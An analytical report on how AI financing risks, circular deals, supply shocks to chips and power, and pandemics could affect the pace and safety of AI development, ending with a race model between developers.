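Hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, include Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They used to pay for new buildings and chips mostly out of profits. A growing share of the money now comes from long-term debt and complicated deals that stay off their balance sheets, according to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026). The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion.

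In a typical off-balance-sheet deal, a hyperscaler takes a minority stake in a separate company that borrows money to build a data centre. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the company uses the rent to repay its lenders. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing". The hyperscaler owes the rent much as it would owe payments on a loan, but most of the debt doesn't appear in its accounts. The lenders are often insurers and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies.

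Other deals are circular, meaning that a company invests in a customer that then buys its products. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 of these in its October 2026 stability report. Investors had provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt since 2023, in return for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). The companies promising that revenue are financially weaker than their investors. About $320 billion of the debt is on the balance sheets of the firms that received the money, and a handful of them account for most of the financing, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). In November the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, put circular financing at just over $1 trillion,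 two-thirds of it debt. Her figure is close to the $950 billion of equity and debt in the 14 deals, while the $1.4 trillion in some headlines counts the promised purchases.

Official warnings became sharper during 2026. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) wrote in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". In April, the IMF said a long war in the Middle East could sharply slow AI investment, but called the effect on stability "modest". By October, it ranked a fall in AI-related shares and debt among the three main dangers to markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others.

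None of these institutions forecasts a crash. Georgieva said on 19 November that she had seen no major correction so far but expected "perhaps a little bit more" correction, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026).

### How the boom could cause the crisis

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy $15 billion of chips. (The figures are invented.) While AI sells well, the promise makes the chip maker's future look secure, and the investment makes the developer look well funded. If customers buy less AI than expected, the developer cancels its orders, and the chip maker loses most of its investment as well as the sales. An ordinary supplier would lose only the sales. The IMF calls the risk of losing both at once "wrong-way risk".

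The losses could then spread. If a developer stops paying for computing, the owner of a data centre may be unable to repay the insurers and credit funds that lent it money. Households that own shares would feel poorer and spend less. In a recession, firms would cut their budgets, including spending on AI, and developers' income would fall again. Some firms may instead buy more AI to replace staff, which would limit developers' losses.

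Money trouble at AI developers would hurt the wider economy because AI investment has been supporting its growth. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) cites estimates that such investment added roughly one percentage point to American growth in 2025. "We have a world economy that is standing on one leg," Georgieva, the IMF's head, said in November, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*. In the IMF's scenario in which AI disappoints, American shares fall by 20 per cent and world output is 1.1 per cent below its expected level by 2028, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *IMF总裁：世界经济单腿站在AI上，循环融资一旦打晃全球金融都要遭殃* (2026). That would be painful but much milder than 2008–9, when world output shrank.

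The scenario may be too mild. The BIS notes that earlier investment booms of this kind ended in recessions (Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) quotes the passage). It also explains that firms would build too much because each fears losing the market to a rival and so spends more than it would alone. As spending rises, the industry's total gain after investment costs shrinks, and in bad scenarios it could become a loss. A disappointment could then turn the boom into "a protracted investment bust", according to the BIS report, which Fortune (2026) covered in June. Governments are also less able than in the past to support their economies, because they already have large debts and interest rates have risen.

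Events unrelated to how well AI works could trigger money trouble at AI developers. In autumn 2026 the chip maker Nvidia lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a month, after reports about the personal conduct of Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November and returned later that month. Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in one November week before prices partly recovered. Nvidia is a major investor in its own customers, and an analyst at the bank UBS estimated that the company could easily take $50 billion out of the system by becoming more cautious. In the polycrisis model, the debts are the slow stress and almost any bad news can be the trigger.

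### Why debt encourages haste

Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) why owners of an indebted company may favour gambles that destroy value. Owners keep whatever is left after the company repays its lenders. If the company can't repay them all, the owners lose their shares but don't have to cover the shortfall.

Take an AI developer choosing how to launch a model, with invented figures in, say, hundreds of millions of dollars. A careful launch, after full testing, makes the company worth 90 for certain. A hasty launch makes it worth 200 with a probability of 0.3, if the model beats its rivals to market and works. Otherwise the company is worth 20. The average is

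0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 = 74

so haste is the worse choice for the company as a whole. How it looks to the owners depends on what the company owes.

| Debt | Launch | Owners get, on average | Lenders get, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Careful | 50 | 40 |
| 40 | Hasty | 48 | 26 |
| 100 | Careful | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | Hasty | 30 | 44 |

With a debt of 40, the owners slightly prefer a careful launch. With a debt of 100, a careful launch leaves them nothing because all 90 goes to the lenders, while a rushed launch gives them a 30 per cent chance of keeping 100. The owners start to prefer a rushed launch when the debt passes about 43. This is well before bankruptcy, since a careful company could still repay everything and have more than half its value left.

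Many developers have raised most of their money by selling shares. A company funded this way can still run out of cash, even if it has no debts to default on. If new investors will pay only for a spectacular result, the company will close even after a modest success, so a target of 100 for the next funding round affects the owners' decisions as a debt of 100 would. Long contracts for computing also resemble debt, since the developer has to pay whether or not anyone buys its model.

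Several things discourage a company in financial trouble from gambling. Lenders understand the temptation and write conditions into their loans, such as limits on new spending. Managers usually want to keep their jobs and reputations, which they would lose if the gamble failed. A company that has nearly run out of money may also be unable to afford the computing needed to serve new customers after a bold launch. But lenders have little reason to insist on safety tests unless an accident would stop the company from repaying them.

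The table also leaves out harm to everyone else. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people take too little care when they could not pay for all the damage they might do. Suppose that a launch could cause damage of 10,000. A company worth 90 could never pay for that, whether it had borrowed 40 or nothing. The legal incentive to prevent a catastrophe is therefore weak even for a rich developer, and debt makes little difference to it. Debt matters more for accidents small enough that a healthy company would have to pay for the damage. These accidents also give a developer early warning of something worse, so a company that stops looking for them may miss the worse danger too.

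### Evidence from other industries

Airlines offer the best-known test of whether financial trouble makes companies less safe, because their accidents are public and their financial accounts are detailed. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that those with lower profits went on to have more accidents and incidents, particularly the smaller carriers. Devra Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) had found no significant relationship. Serious accidents are so rare that a study can easily miss a real effect, or find a false one because of a few unlucky years.

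Workplace injuries are far more common, which makes them easier to study. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after a loss of cash flow, and fell after a gain. The pattern also held for changes in cash that had little to do with how well a firm was run, such as the windfall some companies received from a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, which makes it less likely that bad managers caused both the debts and the injuries. Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam (2017) found a similar pattern in product recalls, which were more likely and more severe at companies with heavy debts.

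Those results fit two explanations. A company may gamble because its owners have little left to lose, as in the table, or it may lack the cash for maintenance and training. An emergency loan would help with a cash shortage but could make the gambling worse.

There is good evidence against the gambling explanation. In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016), Erik Gilje examined oil and gas companies, which can drill near proven wells or explore for new ones. Companies explored less as they came closer to financial distress, and this reduction was concentrated among those whose lenders could watch them closely. But an AI company's lenders would find it harder to tell a risky model from a safe one than to tell an exploratory well from an ordinary one.

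Bankruptcy itself may improve matters. Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios (2013) found that American airlines lost more bags and ran late more often as they approached bankruptcy, but that service improved once they were bankrupt. American law lets a bankrupt company suspend payments to most of its creditors while it reorganises, which frees cash and gives managers a reason to rebuild its reputation. If AI developers followed the same pattern, they would be most dangerous in the months when they were trying to avoid bankruptcy.

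Money trouble can also lead employees to hide problems. Jan Boone and Jan van Ours compared 16 developed countries in *Are Recessions Good for Workplace Safety?* (2006) and found that recorded workplace accidents fell when unemployment rose, but fatal ones didn't. The likely reason is that injured workers feared for their jobs and didn't report their injuries, while deaths couldn't be hidden this way. An engineer at a failing AI developer might keep quiet about a dangerous result for the same reason, and most such results would be much easier to hide than an injury.

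Together, the studies make it fairly likely that financial pressure reduces routine safety work. They provide little evidence of how large the effect would be at an AI developer, where staff write software and the worst kind of accident has never happened.

### Safety staff and testing at AI companies

Nobody appears to have compared safety spending at AI developers with stronger and weaker finances. There are few such companies, most have published little about their budgets, and none of the leading ones has yet gone bankrupt. The direct evidence comes from individual cases, and money trouble was the main cause in only some of them.

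Twitter is the closest match to the theory. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 with about $13 billion of borrowed money that Twitter itself had to repay. A week later he laid off roughly half the staff, saying the company was losing over $4 million a day. The layoffs included nearly all of the team that studied bias and other harms caused by Twitter's algorithms. But Musk also had strong views about what the company should do, and might have cut the team even if the company had been profitable.

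Microsoft was one of the most profitable companies in the world when it laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that an executive had earlier told the team that the company's top leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The layoffs were part of a wider cut of 10,000 jobs, and Microsoft kept other staff working on responsible AI.

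OpenAI cut testing time when money was plentiful. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (*Financial Times*, April 2025) reported that testers who once had months with a new model were getting days. People involved blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced a $40 billion funding round. In 2023, when it also had no shortage of investors, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Former insiders told *Fortune* in 2024 that the team never got close to that amount.

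These cases suggest that AI developers have so far rushed more because they compete for customers than because they fear bankruptcy. A crash could still do harm, because safety teams that lose out while money is plentiful are unlikely to do better when managers have to choose between paying for computing power and paying staff.

Investors' money has also influenced who controls a developer. SoftBank, the main investor in OpenAI's 2025 round, could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. When OpenAI completed the change in October, its nonprofit parent kept formal control, but the company dropped the caps on investors' profits that it had introduced to keep its mission ahead of their interests. Anthropic made a different compromise. In July 2025 Wired reported on a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would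 seek money from Gulf states. He said this would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money. Both companies had many willing investors at the time, and a developer with only one would have less room to bargain.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a small example of what a crash could do to safety research outside AI companies. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed a charitable fund that committed more than $100 million in its first year, partly to work on AI safety. The fund's whole staff resigned within days of the collapse, and researchers counting on its grants had to look for money elsewhere. Other donors replaced some of the lost funding. Much of the money for independent AI safety research still comes from people who made fortunes in technology, so a fall in AI shares could reduce that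 funding while developers were also cutting their own safety teams.

### Who would own the models afterwards

FTX also owned about 8 per cent of Anthropic. The administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors, and the largest buyer was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons. The shares carried no votes, so the buyers gained little power over Anthropic.

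If a frontier developer failed, its creditors would want to sell its most valuable assets, including the trained models. The buyer might not keep the old owner's safeguards or promises about acceptable uses. The security staff needed to guard the models during the sale would also have good reason to look for other jobs. A court can refuse a buyer, and the US government can block a foreign one, but neither has much experience judging whether a bidder could safely run a powerful AI system.

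The most likely buyers are companies with other sources of income. Google, for example, can pay for AI from its advertising business, while an independent developer has little else to sell. A crash could therefore leave two or three giant firms in control of the most capable models. Regulators would have fewer companies to inspect, and those companies could better afford to wait for test results. They would also hold more power, and a government or customer that objected to one would have fewer alternatives.

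A government might rescue a developer instead. The US government took about 61 per cent of General Motors in 2009 and roughly a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for loans to buy chips. She withdrew the remark within a day, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Those statements were made during a boom, and a government that relied on a developer for its defence or health service would find it harder to let the company fail.

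A government rescue of an AI developer would let officials demand better testing in return for the money. But it would also make the government part-owner of a company it had to regulate, and taxpayers would lose money whenever regulators delayed a launch. Bankruptcy can also make it harder to hold a company liable for harm. General Motors sold its business in bankruptcy to a new company, which later argued that the sale protected it from many claims over faulty ignition switches in older cars. In 2016 an appeals court rejected that argument for some of the claims, because the old company had not told the cars' owners about the fault.

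Military contracts could also keep a struggling developer in business. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and survive the loss of its contract because it had plenty of other customers. Even without an emergency law to compel it, a developer with three months of cash left might accept terms that it would have refused a year before, including the removal of limits on surveillance.

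### Cheap computing and discredited warnings

Data centres would still be there after a crash bankrupted their owners. When the telecoms bubble burst in the early 2000s, bankrupt companies left behind far more optical fibre than anyone could use, and others bought it cheaply. Computing power could become cheap in the same way. If the price of renting chips fell by 70 per cent, a group with $30 million could afford a training run that used to cost $100 million. This would help university researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour, but it would also help companies and criminal groups that couldn't previously afford to train a capable model.

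Surplus AI chips would not stay a bargain for as long as surplus fibre did, because they become outdated within several years, while fibre remains useful for decades. Even free chips need a lot of electricity, so the owner of a surplus data centre might switch it off if nobody would pay enough to cover the power bill.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has argued that a crash could also discredit warnings about AI. Developers tell investors that their systems will soon do most kinds of work, and many people who worry about AI catastrophes make a similar forecast. If investors lose a lot of money on that forecast, voters and legislators may decide that the dangers were part of the sales pitch. They would then see a safety bill as a response to a threat that had gone away, even if the models were still improving. The fall in share prices would be poor evidence about the danger, because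 a company can lose money on a powerful product if it spends too much building it or has too many competitors.

Others could draw the opposite lesson and push for stricter regulation. AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and their claim that regulation would damage the economy would be less persuasive after a crash they had helped cause. Savers who had lost their pensions and workers who had already lost their jobs would be likely to support stricter rules. The financial crisis of 2008 led to much tougher rules for banks, but those rules mostly dealt with the risks that had caused the crisis. A law written after an AI crash might similarly limit circular deals and hidden debts without requiring any safety tests.

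### How far a crash would slow progress

The best reason to think a crash would make an AI catastrophe less likely is that it would delay the most dangerous systems. But the delay might be shorter than the loss of money suggests, since progress doesn't come only from larger budgets. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation was used.

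Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so that a developer can get the same result with a sixth of the computing. One can combine this with a budget to get "effective computing":

effective computing = computing the developer can afford × efficiency of its algorithms

In the table, today's level is 1. Apart from the sixfold gain, the figures are invented. In the boom, the computing a developer can afford doubles within a year. In the crash, it immediately falls by 80 per cent and stays there.

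| Case | Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computing after a year | Time to reach 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 6 times | 12 | 1 year |
| Crash, research unaffected | 6 times | 1.2 | 2.3 years |
| Crash, research slows | 3 times | 0.6 | 3.7 years |

The developer in the second row loses four-fifths of its computing but still has slightly more effective computing a year later than it has today. It reaches 12 about fifteen months late. The delay is more than twice as long in the third row, where the crash also slows the discovery of better algorithms.

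The third row may be more accurate. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. AI systems that do research need computing too, so developers would have to divide a smaller supply between running those systems, testing their ideas and serving customers. But an 80 per cent cut is severe. A company with large profits from other businesses might reduce its budget by much less, and one such company would be enough to keep the most advanced AI improving.

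People would probably keep using existing models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If prices tripled after a crash because investors no longer covered developers' losses, a decline at that rate would reverse the increase in about five months. The decline would probably slow, since some of it comes from new models and chips funded by the boom, but cheap computing from failed companies would push prices down.

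The effect of a crash on AI risk also depends on its cause. If investors leave because AI has stopped improving, the danger from more advanced systems was already further away than people thought, and the crash itself did little to lower the risk. If they leave because of a war, a scandal or higher interest rates, the technology will be as promising as before, and someone will eventually pay to develop it.

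Open-weight models that a developer had already released would remain available if it went bankrupt. The Bank of England warns that these models can be cheaper to run than closed ones and that their safeguards are easier for users to disable. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but only while it can afford the staff to do so.

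## Shortages of chips, power and staff, and the question of timing

A developer with plenty of money still needs chips, electricity and skilled people, and a shock can interrupt the supply of all three. Developers train frontier models by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months in data centres that need cooling. *Taiwan drought*, an Interconnected Risks case study from the United Nations University, reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chips at the time of the island's 2021 drought. Its factories need steady power, very pure water, and materials such as helium, which cools chips during manufacture.

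A pandemic would mainly interrupt this work by closing factories and ports and keeping technicians away from the machines they service. A storm, drought or heatwave can cut off power or water, or close a mine that supplies most of the world. A financial crisis leaves the factories intact but reduces the money available for orders, as the previous section discussed. World chip sales fell by 9 per cent in 2009, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

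Nobody can quickly replace a destroyed chip plant. In July's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips, build the factories and reach full production.

### Who went short in 2020–22

When COVID-19 arrived, car makers expected a long slump and cut their orders for chips. Chip makers gave the spare capacity to customers with booming sales, such as makers of computers and data-centre equipment, according to the insurer Allianz. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, found that chip sales to car makers collapsed in the second quarter of 2020, but that demand from people working and studying at home more than made up for the drop. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected, when chip makers had little capacity left. According to the Chicago Fed, cold weather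 in Texas, the drought in Taiwan and an earthquake in Japan made the shortage worse.

According to the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, the typical buyer's stock of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' in 2021. With so little in reserve, a US factory could stop if a chip plant abroad closed for two or three weeks. The Detroit Bureau reports that S&P Global Mobility estimated the shortage reduced world vehicle production by 9.5 million in 2021 and 3 million in 2022.

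AI developers did much better than car makers. The worst shortages were in older kinds of chip, used in cars and medical devices, while AI runs on the newest kinds. Nvidia's sales to data centres rose by 58 per cent, to $10.6 billion, in the financial year that ended in January 2022. They might have risen faster without the shortage, but this growth makes a large slowdown in AI unlikely.

The next chip shortage might affect AI more than the last one did, because AI now uses so much of the supply. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 66 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If TSMC lost half its output and gave everything that remained to high-performance computing customers, they would still get about a quarter less than before, assuming revenue is a fair guide to capacity.

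### A drought, a hurricane and a war

In the first half of 2021, after a year in which no typhoon reached Taiwan, reservoirs fell below 5 per cent of their capacity. The government told chip makers and other technology firms to cut their water use by up to 15 per cent, and stopped irrigating 74,000 hectares of farmland, about a fifth of the island's irrigated land. A rice farmer complained that the chip makers had not noticed the drought (The Japan Times, 2021). TSMC trucked in water and said repeatedly between February and May that its production had not suffered (Barrett, 2021, *Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*).

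In September 2024, Hurricane Helene threatened the supply of another material, quartz. Manufacturers melt silicon for chips in quartz crucibles, nearly all made with quartz from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, according to the Carolina Journal. The storm shut both companies that mine it. One of them, Sibelco, had only minor damage and kept its finished stock, but it needed its power restored, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. It restarted a little over ten days after the storm (Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*), before chip makers could run out.

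The war on Iran, though not a pandemic, climate shock or financial crisis, disrupted the same supply chain for longer. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off Qatar's helium, about 30 per cent of the world's supply. In 2025, Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Chip makers have no affordable substitute for helium. A physicist told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

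Ten weeks into the shortage, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. TSMC had large helium stocks and several suppliers, and recycled 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it used. By July the United States had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). TSMC's revenue rose by 12 per cent between the first and second quarters. In November a chemist who follows the market told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip plant closing.

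In all three cases, chip makers kept going because they had stocks or other suppliers, or because the government put them ahead of farmers. Those defences would have helped less if the drought had lasted another year or the hurricane had destroyed the mines. None of the cases involved direct damage to TSMC's most advanced plants, which would be the worst possibility for AI.

### Data centres and households on one grid

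Electricity is harder to stockpile than helium, and data centres share the supply with other users. PJM runs the largest American power grid, serving 13 states and Washington, D.C. When Winter Storm Fern struck in January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* let PJM make data centres and other large customers run their backup generators as a last resort before it cut off other users. The order exempted generators that hospitals, emergency call centres and water plants relied on, and it cited the energy emergency President Trump had declared a year earlier. A similar order covered Texas. In New York, the department let the grid operator run power plants regardless of limits in environmental permits or state law, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

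The same thing happened in summer, when the department issued two more orders for PJM on 30 June, one to keep specified power plants available and one for backup generators (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather*, 2026). Two days later PJM expected demand to break a record set in 2006, and had permission to reduce supplies to data centres as a last resort (DiGangi, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*, 2026). On the neighbouring grid, New York City's electricity company asked customers not to run several air conditioners at once between 2 and 10 p.m. Demand came close to the record, and Storrow attributed the strain partly to data centres and climate change (*Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*, 2026).

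Data centres also make the grid harder to maintain. Owners of power plants normally shut them for repairs in spring and autumn, when people need little heating or cooling. But data centres use about as much power in October as in July. Souder (2026), head of system operations at the grid operator PJM, warned in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that these quiet seasons are no longer dependable. The day before, PJM had issued emergency alerts because of unseasonal heat.

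Households have reason to resent competing with data centres for power, though data centres are not the main cause of their higher bills. Howland (2026) reported in August, in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, that wholesale power costs on PJM's grid had risen by 46 per cent, to $56.7 billion. Even if data centres' 9 per cent share of those costs were entirely new, it would explain less than a third of the increase.

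So far, these emergencies have threatened AI developers with only minor disruption. A data centre with its own generators can keep computing, and one without enough backup can save its work and resume when the power returns. In a hypothetical case, a data centre that had to shut for ten hours on each of ten days a year would lose about 1 per cent of its computing time. A developer would lose far more if a shortage of power stations or transmission lines delayed its next data centre by a year.

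### Whether an interruption makes AI safer

Whether a delay makes people safer depends on whose work it slows. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers are 24 months from building a dangerous system and that researchers need 30 months to develop safeguards for it. A shock today slows one or both groups for a year.

| Case | Dangerous system ready | Safeguards ready | Time without safeguards |
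|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Developers work at half speed | 30 months | 30 months | None |
| Both work at half speed | 30 months | 36 months | 6 months |
| Developers at three-quarters speed, safety researchers at half | 27 months | 36 months | 9 months |

In the third row, the shock delays the dangerous system by six months, and the only safety benefit is the extra time lawmakers have to act. In the last row, people end up worse off even though AI development has slowed.

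A shortage of chips or power is the most likely to resemble the second row, because training frontier models takes more computing than most safety research does. But safety researchers need some computing too, and managers may protect the training runs first. OpenAI didn't give its safety team the share of computing it had promised, even when money was plentiful. Outside evaluators, such as universities and small non-profits, would also find it harder to pay for scarce chips than the companies they test would.

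A pandemic could more easily produce the situation in the last row. AI agents don't fall ill, so a developer that had automated much of its research could continue while its safety staff were ill or caring for relatives. If testing a model still depended on 20 people and half of them were ill, the developer would have to wait twice as long for the results or launch the model without them. If the developer had automated little of its research, the research would slow down too, so this danger is greater now than in 2020, when less of the work was automated.

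Another reason to doubt that a delay helps is that some safety problems appear only in more capable models, so researchers can't study them until someone builds those models. Progress may also speed up once supplies return. If a developer plans to double its chips in each of two years but the first delivery comes a year late, its supply will quadruple in the second year, leaving less time to test each new model. Such a catch-up is less likely when the delay comes from lost production at a chip plant. American officials found that plants were running at over 90 per cent of capacity during the 2020–22 shortage, so they had little room to make up lost output.

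Many interruptions would affect only some developers. A heatwave in Virginia would hurt companies with data centres there, and damage to TSMC would hurt developers that use its chips more than Chinese developers supplied by domestic factories. If a careful developer is six months ahead of a reckless one, it can spend three months on extra tests and stay in front. If it loses four months to a power shortage, the same tests would put it behind. An interruption to the reckless developer would give the careful one more time for tests. Since the chance of a storm or drought hitting a developer doesn't depend on how careful it is, an uneven delay is about as likely to help as to harm, unless one group is more exposed.

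### The timing objection

Climate change does much of its damage over decades, as seas rise and farmland dries out. Many forecasters expect very capable AI within years. If they are right, the worst of the warming will come too late to affect how people develop AI.

Forecasts published in 2026 differ widely. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Later in November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 per cent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

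The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) chose 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the AI results in mathematics that helped change Patel's mind. The forecasts also concern different milestones, so part of the gap may not be real disagreement.

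These dates affect how likely a shock is to come first. The first worked example used a 0.3 chance of a shock in ten years. If the risk is constant over time, the chance of at least one shock in n years is 1 − 0.7^(n/10).

| Forecast | Date | Chance of a shock before then |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 2030 | 13% |
| Erdil's median | 2040 | 39% |
| Median superforecaster | 2047 | 53% |
| Median expert | 2050 | 58% |

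If Patel's forecast is right, a shock will probably not come first. The dates also affect which supplies matter. New chip plants take so long to reach full production that a crisis that stopped work on them today would have little effect on AI before 2030, but it could have a large effect by 2040.

The main reply to the objection is that slow warming can cause sudden disasters, as slow stresses do in the polycrisis model. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) gives the example of droughts that last several seasons and make wildfires worse when lightning starts them. The climate has already warmed enough to make some disasters more likely, so a serious one could happen before 2050.

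Food prices can rise within months. In summer 2010 a heatwave and drought ruined much of Russia's grain, and the government banned wheat exports in August. World wheat prices roughly doubled between June 2010 and January 2011, partly as a result. Migration can also become a crisis within a year. More than a million people reached Europe by sea in 2015, many of them fleeing the war in Syria. *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* (Kelley et al., 2015) argued that climate change had made a severe drought there more likely, and that the drought contributed to the unrest. *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited* (Selby et al., 2017) found little evidence for this. Both crises took up attention that governments would also need for AI, though neither interrupted the supply of chips.

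The reply shows that climate shocks can matter in time, but not that climate change adds much to the risk from AI before 2030. Most of the chance of a bad harvest or a hurricane in the next four years would exist without climate change. Cutting emissions would hardly change that chance so soon, while spare generators and larger stocks of materials could help within a year or two. The objection also doesn't apply to pandemics and financial crises, which can start in any year. The danger from AI would continue after it matches the best experts, so a shock a few years later could still lead people to deploy such systems hastily or stop checking them.

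### The three shocks compared

A severe financial crisis would probably slow AI the most, because a developer without money has to cut spending on chips, power and staff all at once. In the table, "observed" entries describe past events, and "inferred" entries are judgements from the evidence above.

| | Pandemic | Climate disaster | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Weeks to months (observed) | Hours for a storm, months for a drought (observed) | Days to months (observed) |
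| **Duration** | Two years or more, in waves (observed) | Days for most power emergencies, months for a drought (observed) | One to several years (observed) |
| **Inputs hit** | Staff, factories and shipping (observed) | Power, water and materials from a single region (observed) | Money (observed), then new chip plants and data centres (inferred) |
| **Effect on the pace of AI** | Small if like COVID-19, larger if it closes advanced chip plants (inferred) | Small and brief, unless it destroys an advanced chip plant (inferred) | Probably the largest slowdown, but uneven between rich and poor developers (inferred) |

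## Racing between states and between companies

A shock that delays one developer but not another changes the gap between them, which affects how many precautions each is willing to take. A shock may also change how much each developer minds losing. The best-known mathematical model of an AI race includes both factors.

### How a rival makes a leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

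A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the laggard can expect a payoff of (1 − e) × s. To overtake, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is also what it can then expect to gain. Overtaking is worthwhile if

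s − d > (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety at or below d/e, and has no reason to go lower. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can afford complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − d/e, as in these invented cases:

| Case | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Risk of disaster |
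|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shock raises enmity | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shock raises enmity and delays the laggard | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shock raises enmity and delays the leader | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

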